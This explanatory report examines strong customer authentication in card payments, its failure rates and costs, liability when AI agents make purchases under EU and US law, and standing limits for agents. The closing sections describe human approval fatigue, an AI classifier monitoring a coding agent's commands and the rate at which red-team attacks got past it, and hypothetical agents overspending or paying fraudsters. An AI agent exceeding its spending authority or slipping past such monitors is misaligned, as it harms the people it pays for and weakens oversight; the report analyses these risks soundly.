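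The card industry calls an issuer's request for a code or a fingerprint a *challenge*. It calls a payment *frictionless* if the issuer authenticates it without a challenge.

A merchant can lose a sale during a challenge if the buyer gives up, a code never arrives or the bank's page doesn't load. The issuer can also decline the payment, sometimes because it rejects an exemption the merchant requested. Even a successful challenge takes time. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that 3-D Secure added one to two minutes to a purchase in tests by CMSPI, a payments consultancy for retailers.

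Published failure rates depend heavily on which payments they count. Arcot (2026), a Broadcom business that runs 3-D Secure for card issuers, reports worldwide results for 224 million payments in February 2026. Of every 1,000 payments, issuers approved about 585 without a challenge and challenged about 391, of which 311 succeeded and 80 failed. The other 24 presumably failed without a challenge. Failed challenges were therefore about 20 percent of all challenges, or 8 percent of all payments.

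Some of the 80 buyers who failed were fraudsters, whom the check is supposed to stop. Forter's *PSD2* (2026) tries to exclude them by counting only buyers whom Forter's own software had judged genuine. Of about 723,000 such buyers who faced a challenge in Europe, around one in six failed or gave up. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026), from another fraud-prevention company, gives separate rates for challenges and for all payments sent to 3-D Secure.

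| Source | Payments counted | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arcot, worldwide, February 2026 | All payments sent to 3-D Secure | 10.5% |
| Arcot, worldwide, February 2026 | Challenges only | 20.5% |
| Ravelin, Europe, January to July 2025 | All payments sent to 3-D Secure | 17% |
| Ravelin, Europe, January to July 2025 | Challenges only | 25% |
| Forter, Europe, June 2026 | Challenges to buyers it had judged genuine | About 17% |

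Forter sells a service that reduces the number of challenges, so a high failure rate helps its case. Arcot has the opposite interest, because it wants merchants to send more payments through 3-D Secure.

The causes of failure are harder to establish than the totals. Timeouts account for 55.4 percent of Arcot's failed challenges, but a challenge can time out because the buyer lost interest or because the code never arrived. Forter attributes 27.8 percent of authentication failures to rejected exemptions, 15.6 percent to other refusals by issuers, 12.6 percent to abandonment and 11.5 percent to technical faults. These categories cover only about two-thirds of the failures, but if the figures are roughly right, merchants lose more payments to issuers' decisions than to buyers who give up.

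Many merchants miss these losses because they track only the share of payments that issuers approve at the authorization step. A buyer who gives up during authentication never reaches that step, so the approval rate can stay high while sales fall.

### Forecasts and later measurements

The payment company Stripe published the best-known forecast, *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*, about three months before SCA took effect in September 2019. The firm 451 Research surveyed 500 payment professionals and 1,000 consumers in five countries, and predicted that Europe would lose €57 billion of online economic activity in the first year. Stripe had a commercial interest in the result because it was selling software to help merchants comply.

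Regulators then phased in enforcement for online card payments, mostly by the end of 2020 or during 2021, so the abrupt change assumed in the forecast never happened. The same survey found that 52 percent of shoppers who abandon a purchase then buy from a competitor, so many of these sales are not lost to merchants as a whole. Forter's 2026 report still lists the €57 billion among its headline figures as losses attributed to SCA, although its text makes clear that this was a projection.

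CMSPI's forecast was almost twice as large, warning of €108.1 billion in lost sales if merchants did not get more time to prepare. In CMSPI's tests, 35 percent of payments through the newer version of 3-D Secure failed, including 25 percent that buyers abandoned. CMSPI's clients are merchants, who stood to gain from a delay.

Retailers reported similar failure rates once enforcement began. EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), a letter from the retail lobby to the European Banking Authority, put the average failure rate at 31 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent before SCA. CMSPI estimated a failure rate of 24 percent for July 2021, with more than €75 billion of annual sales at risk, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA Economic Impact Assessment July 2021 analysis* (2021). The Paypers' *CMSPI releases its SCA Economic Impact Assessment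 for September 2021* (2021) reports that CMSPI's estimates had risen to 29 percent and €90 billion by September.

CMSPI appears to have calculated its loss estimates by multiplying each failure rate by a year's online sales, because dividing each estimate by its rate gives roughly €310 billion. It does not appear to have subtracted payments that would have failed anyway or buyers who tried again. Its country figures for September cover only payments that faced a challenge. If the European average is also limited to those payments, applying it to all online sales exaggerates the loss further, because many payments are never challenged.

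CMSPI had also estimated that wrongly refused payments cost European retailers more than €20 billion a year before SCA added any friction, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion*. Some failures that merchants blamed on SCA therefore had older causes.

Microsoft isolated the effect better by sending a small, random share of its online card payments through SCA from September 2019, so the buyers who faced the check should have resembled those who did not. Out-Law's *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate* reports that few challenges succeeded, many buyers abandoned their purchases, and even successful challenges took a long time. Issuers did approve more payments once buyers had completed a challenge. The test is good evidence that early authentication lost sales, but the article gives no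 figures, and issuers in six EU countries had not yet enabled SCA.

### The European Commission's estimate of costs and savings

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) cites a study by the consultancy VVA and the think tank CEPS in its evaluation of PSD2. The study estimated the one-off cost of introducing SCA at about €5 billion, of which banks paid about €3.9 billion, merchants €0.8 billion, and newer payment and account-data firms €0.3 billion.

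The study put the value of failed transactions at up to €33.5 billion. The European Commission points out that merchants lose less than this, because a merchant that fails to sell a €100 coat keeps the coat and loses only the profit. The Commission also assumes that most of these buyers bought in a physical shop or paid another way instead.

The evaluation weighs these costs against a reduction in fraud worth about €0.9 billion a year. If SCA caused no lost sales, that saving would repay the €5 billion in about five and a half years. But suppose merchants earn a 20 percent margin and one in ten of the failed sales is lost for good. The lost profit on €33.5 billion of failed sales would then be €0.67 billion. If one in five is lost for good, it would be €1.34 billion, more than a year's savings from fraud. The result depends on how many buyers came back, which the evaluation doesn't measure.

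The estimate of fraud savings is also uncertain. It relies on early data comparing payments with and without SCA, and those payments differ in other ways. According to the evaluation, evidence on PSD2's costs and benefits is scarce. Some people without smartphones can no longer pay online or look at their accounts, a harm the evaluation describes but leaves out of its totals.

### Evidence from Italian banks

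*Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience* (Ardizzi, 2017) examines what happened to online spending as Italian card issuers adopted 3-D Secure. Ardizzi, an economist at the Bank of Italy, used half-yearly reports between 2011 and 2016 from up to 58 issuers, which handled about 80 percent of the country's online credit card payments.

The main model is

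ln(online spending per card) = a + b × (share of payments authenticated) + controls

It also controls for lasting differences between issuers, such as their customers' wealth, and for changes that affect every issuer, such as the growth of online shopping. It then tests whether an issuer's customers spent less online when 3-D Secure covered more of their payments.

Each extra percentage point of authenticated payments went with about 0.3 percent less online spending per card. The estimate of b is −0.34, with a standard error of 0.11, and it barely changes when Ardizzi adds controls such as the issuer's market share. Models that account for past spending, and use earlier data to reduce the risk of reverse causation, give values of b between −0.34 and −0.46. Each extra percentage point of authenticated payments also went with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of cards used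 online at all.

If the same relationship held from no authentication to full authentication, spending per card would fall by 29 percent. That probably overstates lost sales, because some buyers seem to have switched cards. Prepaid cards mostly lacked 3-D Secure before 2015, and in Ardizzi's main model, spending on them rose as issuers applied the protocol to credit cards. The rise in prepaid spending is less certain than the main result, since it was not significant under the alternative method.

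Issuers also chose when to adopt 3-D Secure, and other changes at the same time could have affected spending. The data don't distinguish a forgotten password from a quick code by text message, and they date from before most buyers could approve a payment with a fingerprint. Ardizzi did not examine how much fraud the checks prevented. The study is still the most careful evidence that authentication reduces card use, and it comes from a central bank economist with no commercial interest in the result.

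### Why the same check loses more buyers in some countries

*The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea of Stripe, compares payments that Stripe handles in France, the UK and Japan, all of which require authentication. French issuers challenge buyers about twice as often as issuers elsewhere in the EEA, yet France has high conversion. Challenges succeed most often in the UK. Batra and Blujdea conclude that the quality of the authentication process matters more than how often issuers use it.

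Forter's figures fit this pattern. Among challenged buyers it had judged genuine, 6.9 percent failed or gave up in the UK and 16.2 percent in France, compared with 24.5 percent in Germany and 25.5 percent in Austria. Within Germany, the rate was 21.5 percent at the online bank N26 and 30.7 percent at the Sparkassen savings banks, although both operate under the same law.

Part of the explanation is technical. More than three-quarters of British challenges take place in a banking app, mostly with a fingerprint or face scan. According to Forter, many traditional German and Italian issuers instead send the buyer to a separate web page designed for desktop computers, which can break on a phone. At the major issuers it studied, genuine buyers failed or gave up 7 to 12 percentage points more often on phones than on computers. British issuers also had an extra year to prepare.

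Familiarity may matter as well. Batra and Blujdea note that French shoppers had used chip cards with PINs for years before most other countries adopted them, and that Japanese shoppers already knew one-time passwords and banking apps. In the United States, where 3-D Secure is less familiar, Stripe found that issuers often declined payments because the merchant had requested it, which they treated as a sign of fraud. An American merchant that added the check could lose sales before the buyer saw a challenge. This may be changing, since Ravelin's success rate for 3-D Secure in North America rose from 61 percent in early 2024 to 85 percent a year later.

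A country where issuers challenge more buyers can lose fewer sales if a smaller share of those buyers give up. In a hypothetical country where issuers challenge 800 of 1,000 buyers and 7 percent of those give up, merchants lose 56 sales. If issuers challenge 300 and 25 percent of those give up, merchants lose 75.

The frequency of challenges still matters, because each avoidable one risks losing a buyer. The clothing retailer ASOS used to send all its online EEA sales through 3-D Secure. Forter reports an 83 percent cut in challenges, with failures and abandonment held to 3 percent. Frequent challenges can also inflate an issuer's success rate. An issuer that challenges almost everyone includes many routine purchases from familiar phones, which are easier to authenticate than the unusual purchases a more selective issuer may challenge.

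### Japan's 2025 mandate

Japan began requiring authentication for online card payments in April 2025. According to Batra and Blujdea, the number of payments that Stripe sent through 3-D Secure then quadrupled, and 60 percent of them were frictionless. Businesses had an average conversion rate of 93 percent, and disputes fell more than 30 percent from the same period a year earlier.

If conversion here means the share of attempted payments that succeed, authentication cost these businesses at most 7 percent of their sales, even if it caused every failure. That is far below the 35 percent failure rate in CMSPI's tests. A well-prepared mandate evidently doesn't need to cause the losses that merchants feared in Europe.

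The figures are weaker evidence of how much the mandate changed. Batra and Blujdea don't give the conversion rate before April 2025, so it may have fallen since then. They also don't compare Japan with a similar country that had no mandate. Disputes include complaints about goods as well as fraud. Stripe credits part of the result to its own software, which it sells to merchants facing such rules.

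### Good sales lost under liability

Merchants that are liable for fraud also lose good sales, because they refuse some genuine orders that look suspicious. These false declines are harder to count than failed challenges, because a merchant seldom learns whether a buyer it refused was honest. The available figures come from industry surveys and companies that sell fraud prevention.

Forter cites a 2024 survey by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, in which merchants around the world rejected about 6 percent of online orders. They believed 2 to 10 percent of those rejections were mistakes. By that estimate, merchants turned away 12 to 60 genuine buyers for every 10,000 orders. Fraud takes about $20 of every $10,000 in remote US debit payments, so the two problems appear roughly similar in size.

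Forter also cites research by the consultancy Javelin, which estimates that the revenue merchants lose to false declines and unnecessary friction is 13 times their losses to fraud. The survey figures don't support such a large ratio for merchants' own rejections. Declines by issuers could account for some of the difference.

Arcot reports that issuers decline 15 to 20 percent of payments when merchants send them straight to authorization without extra data. Many of those refusals are correct because the payer lacks funds or is committing fraud. Better evidence of wrongful refusals comes from a service that Arcot promotes in the United States, which passes details such as the buyer's device to the issuer without challenging the buyer or shifting liability. Issuers that combine these data with Arcot's risk scores report approving 1.5 to 3 percent more low-risk payments. If most of the extra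 payments are genuine, issuers had been wrongly refusing one or two of every hundred low-risk payments.

Forter estimates that poorly implemented 3-D Secure typically reduces conversion in Europe by 2 to 3.5 percent. Neither company explains its estimate in enough detail to compare them precisely, but the estimates suggest that firms still lose good customers when they are free to choose their own checks. Those losses are harder to see, because a refused buyer may be told only that the card didn't work.

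Better information can reduce both fraud and false declines. The American travel site Priceline moved its fraud decisions to before authorization, used 3-D Secure more selectively and gave issuers more information. Forter, which supplied the system, reports that completed purchases rose by 1 percent, bank declines fell by 3.4 percent and chargebacks fell by 25 percent.

### When a check is worth making

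The costs and benefits of a check can be compared for a single order. Let p be the probability that the order is fraudulent, L the loss if it is, and m the merchant's margin on a genuine sale. Without a check, the merchant can expect to earn

(1 − p)m − pL

Now suppose a check stops a share e of fraud, drives away a share f of good buyers, and costs c each time. The merchant can then expect to earn

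(1 − p)(1 − f)m − p(1 − e)L − c

The check pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which means that

e·p·L > (1 − p)·f·m + c

The left side is the fraud loss that the check prevents. The right side is the profit lost with the good buyers it drives away, plus the cost of running it. The check breaks even when

p = (f·m + c) / (e·L + f·m)

Suppose a €100 order has a margin of €20, and a fraudulent order costs the merchant €100: €80 in goods and €20 in fees and staff time. If the check stops half of fraud, loses 2 percent of good buyers and costs nothing to run, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 50.4, or about 0.8 percent. The merchant should check an order with a 1 percent chance of fraud but not one with a 0.5 percent chance.

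None of these inputs is a measurement, and the threshold is sensitive to them:

| Change to the illustrative example | Check if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.8% |
| The check loses 0.5% of good buyers | 0.2% |
| The check loses 7% of good buyers | 2.7% |
| The check loses 25% of good buyers | 9.1% |
| The check stops 90% of fraud | 0.4% |
| The margin is €5 | 0.2% |
| The check costs €0.20 | 1.2% |

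If no buyer who fails a challenge comes back, the 7 and 25 percent rows roughly match Forter's figures for the UK and Germany. The probability of fraud that justifies a challenge would then be more than three times as high for a German merchant as for a British one.

Average fraud rates are far below most of these thresholds. The rate for online payments with French cards was 0.124 percent in 2025, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of OSMP, France's payment-security observatory. At that rate, challenging every buyer in the example would pay only if it drove away fewer than about 0.3 percent of good buyers. Fraud would be higher without the checks French issuers already make, but even triple the 2025 rate would be less than half the 0.8 percent threshold.

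The case for checking is much stronger when a merchant or issuer can identify the risky orders. Suppose 20 of 10,000 orders are fraudulent, and 15 of them are among the 1,000 orders that a risk score ranks as most suspicious. With the original inputs, checking all 10,000 orders prevents €1,000 of fraud losses but costs €3,992 in lost profit. Checking only those 1,000 prevents €750 of fraud losses and costs €394 in lost profit.

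French policy makes this kind of selection easier. Since January 2026, issuers have had to reject almost all online payments that bypass 3-D Secure if the acquirer is in the EEA, apart from merchant-initiated transactions. A payment can go through 3-D Secure without a challenge, so the rule gives the issuer data without always interrupting the buyer. In 2025, domestic payments that went through 3-D Secure without SCA had a fraud rate of 3 basis points, half the rate for those with SCA. OSMP takes this as a sign that issuers are exempting the right payments.

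The threshold also depends on who decides. If authentication moves liability to the issuer, the merchant avoids even the losses from fraud the check misses. For the merchant, e is then effectively 1, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percent. The merchant will therefore request some checks that cost more in lost sales than they save in fraud overall.

Authentication also helps and harms people in ways that don't affect the merchant's profit. When a check sends a buyer to a competitor, the merchant counts a lost sale, although the competitor gains it. The merchant has little reason to count the minute each successful buyer spends on a challenge, or the hours a fraud victim spends sorting out an account. A regulator that counted all of these effects could reasonably require a check that merchants would skip, or exempt a payment that they would rather authenticate.

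## What happens when an AI agent makes the payment

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a Friday flight to Lisbon for at most €500. The agent might buy the right flight for €520. It might pay €480 but book Saturday instead. Or it might pay €480 to a criminal through a fake airline website.

Lawmakers wrote the payment rules with people in mind. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a briefing from the law firm Ashurst, points out that PSD2 does not mention AI. In the United States, no federal regulator had issued specific guidance on agents' consumer payments by January 2026, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks. Much therefore depends on whether the customer approved the particular payment or only gave the agent permission earlier.

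### Why an agent can't authenticate as its user

SCA verifies the payer, so its elements have to belong to the payer. If the user tells an agent the PIN, it is no longer something only the user knows. A face scan has to show the user's face. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), another law firm's briefing, observes that no current EU or UK rule explicitly covers authentication started by something other than a human. Sharing credentials can also hurt the user in a later dispute, because PSD2 requires customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and Ashurst notes that card contracts commonly forbid sharing them.

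The simplest way to comply is to have the customer approve the payment at checkout. The agent chooses the flight and fills in the form, then the issuer shows the amount and the airline's name on the customer's phone, and the customer approves with a fingerprint. This also satisfies dynamic linking, because the price and the payee are known by then.

The law requires the payment provider to authenticate the payer, so a face scan in the agent's own app may not be enough. A bank can have another company do this. The final compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require a technology company that provides and verifies the elements of strong customer authentication to have an outsourcing agreement with the payment provider.

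Authenticating in advance is harder. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user has already passed strong customer authentication. Suppose the user authenticates on Monday and the agent finds a fare on Thursday. On Monday there is no price or airline yet, so a code issued then can't be linked to either. The EU's rule for hotel deposits lets a code cover a maximum sum, but it assumes the payer is already dealing with a particular merchant. Freshfields says firms may need guidance from regulators.

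The exemptions offer little help with a flight. For a €480 ticket, a provider can use TRA only if its remote card fraud rate is at most 1 basis point, and the EEA average is about 9. For a €520 ticket, no provider can use it. The bank's fraud software may also flag an agent that pays from an unfamiliar device or makes many payments within seconds.

If the customer has put an airline on the bank's list of trusted beneficiaries, the agent can pay that airline without a new check. This would probably keep the money from going to the fake website, which is not on the list. It wouldn't prevent the overspend or the wrong flight, because the exemption depends only on the payee.

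### The new test for merchant-initiated payments

An agent's purchase could avoid SCA if it counted as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). PSD2 doesn't define the term, so firms rely on the EBA's published answers, but the Payment Services Regulation would define it. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) applies the Council's first-reading text to AI agents and concludes that a purchase the customer asked for does not qualify.

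Berryman's main reason is that the customer triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something. The definition in Article 3(67) also requires the customer to give the mandate to the merchant, under an agreement between them. Someone who asks an agent to find a flight has usually given a mandate to the agent and may never have dealt with the airline. Article 91(2) lifts the SCA requirement only if the payment takes place "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

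A customer could argue that nobody is involved at the moment of payment when an agent acts on an instruction given weeks earlier, such as "buy when the fare drops below €500". Even then, the mandate would be with the wrong party. Merchants can label an agent's purchase as a payment of their own in a 3-D Secure message, but Berryman notes that this only records the merchant's description and doesn't settle the legal question.

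A standing agreement with the merchant itself could still work. The customer might authorize an airline to charge a card whenever it has a Friday seat to Lisbon for under €500. They would pass SCA once, when setting this up online with a payment provider involved, and the airline could then take the payment without another check. But the customer would need a separate agreement with every airline, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent compare them.

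This is one specialist's reading of a text that is not yet law. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed regulation in May by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The full Parliament still has to vote. Berryman reports that the committee's chair said in May she would recommend accepting the text without amendments.

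The regulation's exclusion for commercial agents could matter more than the MIT test. The April compromise text excludes payments made through a "commercial agent" with real scope to negotiate or conclude a purchase for only the buyer or only the seller. A company whose AI shops solely for the buyer might claim to be such an agent, but a platform that acts for both sides could not. Ashurst observes that neither the EU nor the UK framework was designed with AI in this role in mind. The EBA would have a year after the regulation takes effect to issue guidelines on the exclusion.

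### The three flights under EU law

If the customer approved the payment at checkout, the bank can argue in all three cases that it was authorized. The customer's phone showed the amount and the payee, which were €520 and the airline, €480 and the airline, or €480 and the criminal's trading name. The phone did not have to show the travel date. The customer therefore bears the loss first and has to pursue the airline, the agent's developer or the criminal.

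The customer may still get the money back through a chargeback, because no ticket arrived. The new regulation's refund right for victims of fake bank calls would probably not help, because this criminal impersonated an airline rather than a bank.

The law is much less clear if the agent paid under an earlier permission and nobody asked the customer to authenticate.

If an agent with a €500 budget buys a €520 flight, the customer can say that they consented to spend only €500. The bank can answer that the customer let the agent use the card, and that the limit was only between the customer and the developer. PSD2 requires consent to be given in the form the customer agreed with the bank. Ashurst therefore warns that a customer's agreement with a merchant or another third party may not be enough for an agent to use the card. On that reading, the bank might lack valid consent for any payment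 the agent makes, including one within the budget.

If the payment is unauthorized, the issuer must first refund it in full, since nobody applied strong customer authentication. In theory, a customer could fly to Lisbon and reclaim the full €520 because the agent overspent by €20. A court might avoid that result by treating the payment as authorized and leaving the customer to claim the €20 from the developer.

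When the agent bought the Saturday flight, it paid an airline less than €500, as the customer had agreed. If the earlier permission was valid consent, the payment is probably authorized and the customer bears the loss, because the mistake concerns only what the agent bought.

If a fake airline's website captures the customer's card details and a criminal then uses them, the criminal has made the payment without the customer's consent, and the card issuer has to refund it. If the agent itself sends the money, it is unclear whether the customer's permission covers only real airlines or any website the agent judges to be one. RUSI's example of an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice raises the same problem under UK law.

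In a 2025 Council of the European Union negotiating paper, Slovenia asked to keep an article under which a payment by a third party acting without the user's consent would not count as authorized. Such an article would clearly cover payments by a thief, but it would not determine whether an agent that has permission to pay is acting without consent when it is deceived by a fake website.

### Giving a debit card to software

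In the United States, a debit card payment is unauthorized under Regulation E only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a consumer gives another person an access device, such as a card or login details, that person's payments are not unauthorized, even if they exceed what the consumer allowed. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments.

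If someone lends a colleague a debit card to buy a $20 lunch and the colleague spends $200, the cardholder bears the whole loss. The $50 and $500 caps do not apply.

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is in the colleague's position. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats the matter as largely settled and holds customers responsible when they give credentials to a third party, "human or AI". The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. Its white paper draws on a two-day symposium in 2025 on AI agents' payments, attended by banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Some participants questioned whether the law of agency covers software at all. The standard American summary of that law describes an agent as a person who agrees to act for another, and an agent owes duties such as loyalty and care.

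Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, which excludes a computer program, but that may not help the customer. If the software is a tool, like a web browser, then the customer started the payment and it was not unauthorized. If the company that runs the software started the payment, the customer may have furnished the card to an organization, which counts as a person.

A customer might do better to argue that they never furnished the agent with the access it used. If they stored a card in a wallet that is supposed to release it only after a face scan, they have arguably not given the agent access for purchases without one. Regulation E also protects consumers against anyone who obtains an access device through fraud.

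In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer, warns banks that they could end up paying for agents' mistakes. He gives the example of an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether the customer could claim that someone fraudulently induced them to hand over the card by implying that the agent would never do this. That claim would be difficult to make if the developer made an honest mistake, but stronger if the developer advertised spending limits knowing that the agent ignored them.

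A payment also counts as unauthorized only if the consumer gets no benefit from it. A customer who flies to Lisbon on the $520 ticket has benefited, so the payment is probably not unauthorized, whatever the legal status of the software.

### Apparent authority and credit cards

Regulation Z's test for credit cards is whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder gives *actual* authority by telling someone to buy a ticket. *Implied* authority covers what naturally goes with that task, such as paying the booking fee. *Apparent* authority arises when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone has permission, even if the cardholder has privately set a limit.

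If a cardholder sets up an agent with a $500 limit and the agent gives an airline valid card details, the airline cannot see the limit. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best, and asks what would happen if an attacker had taken control of the agent.

Whether the cardholder benefited also matters. The association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. Because the cardholder had profited from the arrangement, the court did not allow a claim of unauthorized use, even though another person might have made the charges.

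The probable results for the flight to Lisbon, assuming that the customer gave the agent permission in advance, are:

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $520 for the right flight | Authorized; the customer bears the loss | Authorized if the agent had apparent authority; the customer then bears the loss |
| The agent paid $480 for the wrong flight | Authorized; the customer bears the loss | Authorized, but the customer can try a billing dispute; the merchant pays if it succeeds |
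| The agent sent $480 to a criminal | Authorized if the access-device exception covers software; the customer then bears the loss | Even if authorized, the customer can dispute the missing ticket; the issuer gives credit and tries to recover the money |
| The criminal took the card details from the agent and charged $480 | Unauthorized; the bank refunds a customer who reports in time | Unauthorized; the issuer refunds the customer |

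Credit cards give the customer more ways to recover the money because a billing dispute does not depend on who had authority. But if the customer disputes the Saturday flight, the airline can reply that it sold the ticket the agent ordered. Most states have adopted a law that lets two computer programs form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms, so the purchase may bind the customer.

In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer can argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. The agent had authority to choose a connection, so the dispute is about whether it chose reasonably.

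Debit cardholders may still get a chargeback under the card networks' rules if the fake airline never supplies a ticket. But the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may stop using cards and pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It is unclear how far Regulation E covers such payments, and stablecoin networks may not offer chargebacks.

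### Who thinks the loss belongs to whom

Banks have reason to resist paying for mistakes they could not see. The Consumer Bankers Association expects customers to turn to their banks when an agent's purchase goes wrong, even if another company caused the problem. It considers new laws unlikely in the short term and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. But banks disagree about leaving the matter to the industry. In testimony to Congress, a witness for the Bank Policy Institute urged regulators and lawmakers to consider what should happen when an agent makes a payment it was not authorized to make (*AI agents raise new questions around liability*).

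Merchants fear paying for decisions they had no part in. Goodwin expects that some customers who dislike an agent's choice will claim there was a problem with delivery. A merchant with too many of these disputes can lose the ability to take cards. A large airline can use a contract to make the agent's developer cover these losses, but a small guesthouse probably can't.

The New York enforcement attorney took the view most favourable to customers, arguing that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Economic theory supports this for the $520 flight, because the developer can build in a firm spending limit more cheaply than anyone else can catch the excess. The argument is weaker for the Saturday flight if the customer's instruction was vague. In the fake airline case, the acquirer that accepted the criminal as a merchant may also have been well placed to prevent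 the loss.

American customers can already try to sue the developer over a defective product or a broken promise. Participants in the symposium doubted that many would do so over small sums. Legal fees can exceed the loss, and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from bringing a class action. An agent that overspends by $20 on each of 100,000 bookings could cost its users $2 million without any of them having a claim worth pursuing.

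### Banks' terms for AI agents

In late 2026, several American banks began to set their own rules for agents. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Customers can still let some outside services read their account data. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize, and believes a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase has also said it will block agents from client accounts.

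These policies are about more than safety. According to Albu, banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit the customers and deprive the banks of cheap funding.

Other terms concern who pays. In November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that major banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for agents' errors. A business blog post, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), names Citi, PNC and Citizens. In December, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. Lawyers also expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

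The terms may have less legal force than they appear to, because US law does not let consumers waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If Regulation E treats an agent's debit payment as authorized, the customer is liable even without the new term. If it treats the payment as unauthorized, the term can't remove the cap on the customer's liability. A warning could still discourage people from making valid claims, as USAA's threats did in the payday-loan disputes.

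### What the bank can see

Under both EU and US law, the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized, but the best evidence is often the customer's conversation with the agent, which the developer holds.

Banks could ask for more information. Freshfields describes automated checks that would compare a payment with the user's original instructions before it goes through. The bank could then stop the $520 payment, and perhaps the Saturday flight if the airline also sent the travel date. The checks would require developers and merchants to share data in a common format, and some customers may not want their bank to read what they tell an agent. A bank that received the instructions and approved the payment anyway would find it harder to blame the customer.

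An agent may also get access to more of a bank account than a purchase requires, according to PYMNTS. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

According to Goodwin, Visa now requires companies whose agents make payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. A company that follows these rules can probably avoid Visa's penalties, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding its authority. Good records, such as signed mandates, would make the $520 case fairly easy to decide. They would help less in the case of the one-hour connection, because the passenger never thought to mention how long it takes to clear customs.

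## Standing limits in place of approval for each action

Suppose a company has an AI agent that makes 10,000 purchases a day at €2 each, such as single lookups in paid databases. If an employee spent five seconds reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 14 hours a day and, at €30 an hour, cost about €417. If one purchase in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer who caught all of them would save the company €20 a day.

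A *standing limit* restricts the amount, rate, counterparty or duration of an agent's actions, and the agent may act within it without further approval. Someone still gives permission beforehand, but one decision covers many actions.

### How carefully people review repeated requests

The best current evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

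Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

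The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A shell command is also harder to read than "€480 to an airline". Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that repetition makes review worse, but the testers missed most of the danger even in the early reviews.

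Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Asking about every action can therefore protect users less than asking only about a few important ones.

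People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Some of that gap may arise because people disagree with plans more often than with commands, but it is still a reason to focus people's attention on setting the limits. Someone who approves a few agent purchases a month may never tire of it, and approving each one with a fingerprint is still practical for that person.

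Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate AI classifier to review each action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 percent of attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. An attack that gets past the classifier once may also work on every other user, so users still need a limit on what the agent can lose.

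### One fault repeated across many actions

High frequency is also a problem for liability. Suppose the company's agent makes independent mistakes in 0.1 percent of its 10,000 daily purchases. These mistakes will waste about €20 on an average day, and more than €40 on fewer than one day in 500. The company can plan for such a loss, though, and the agent's developer could easily refund it.

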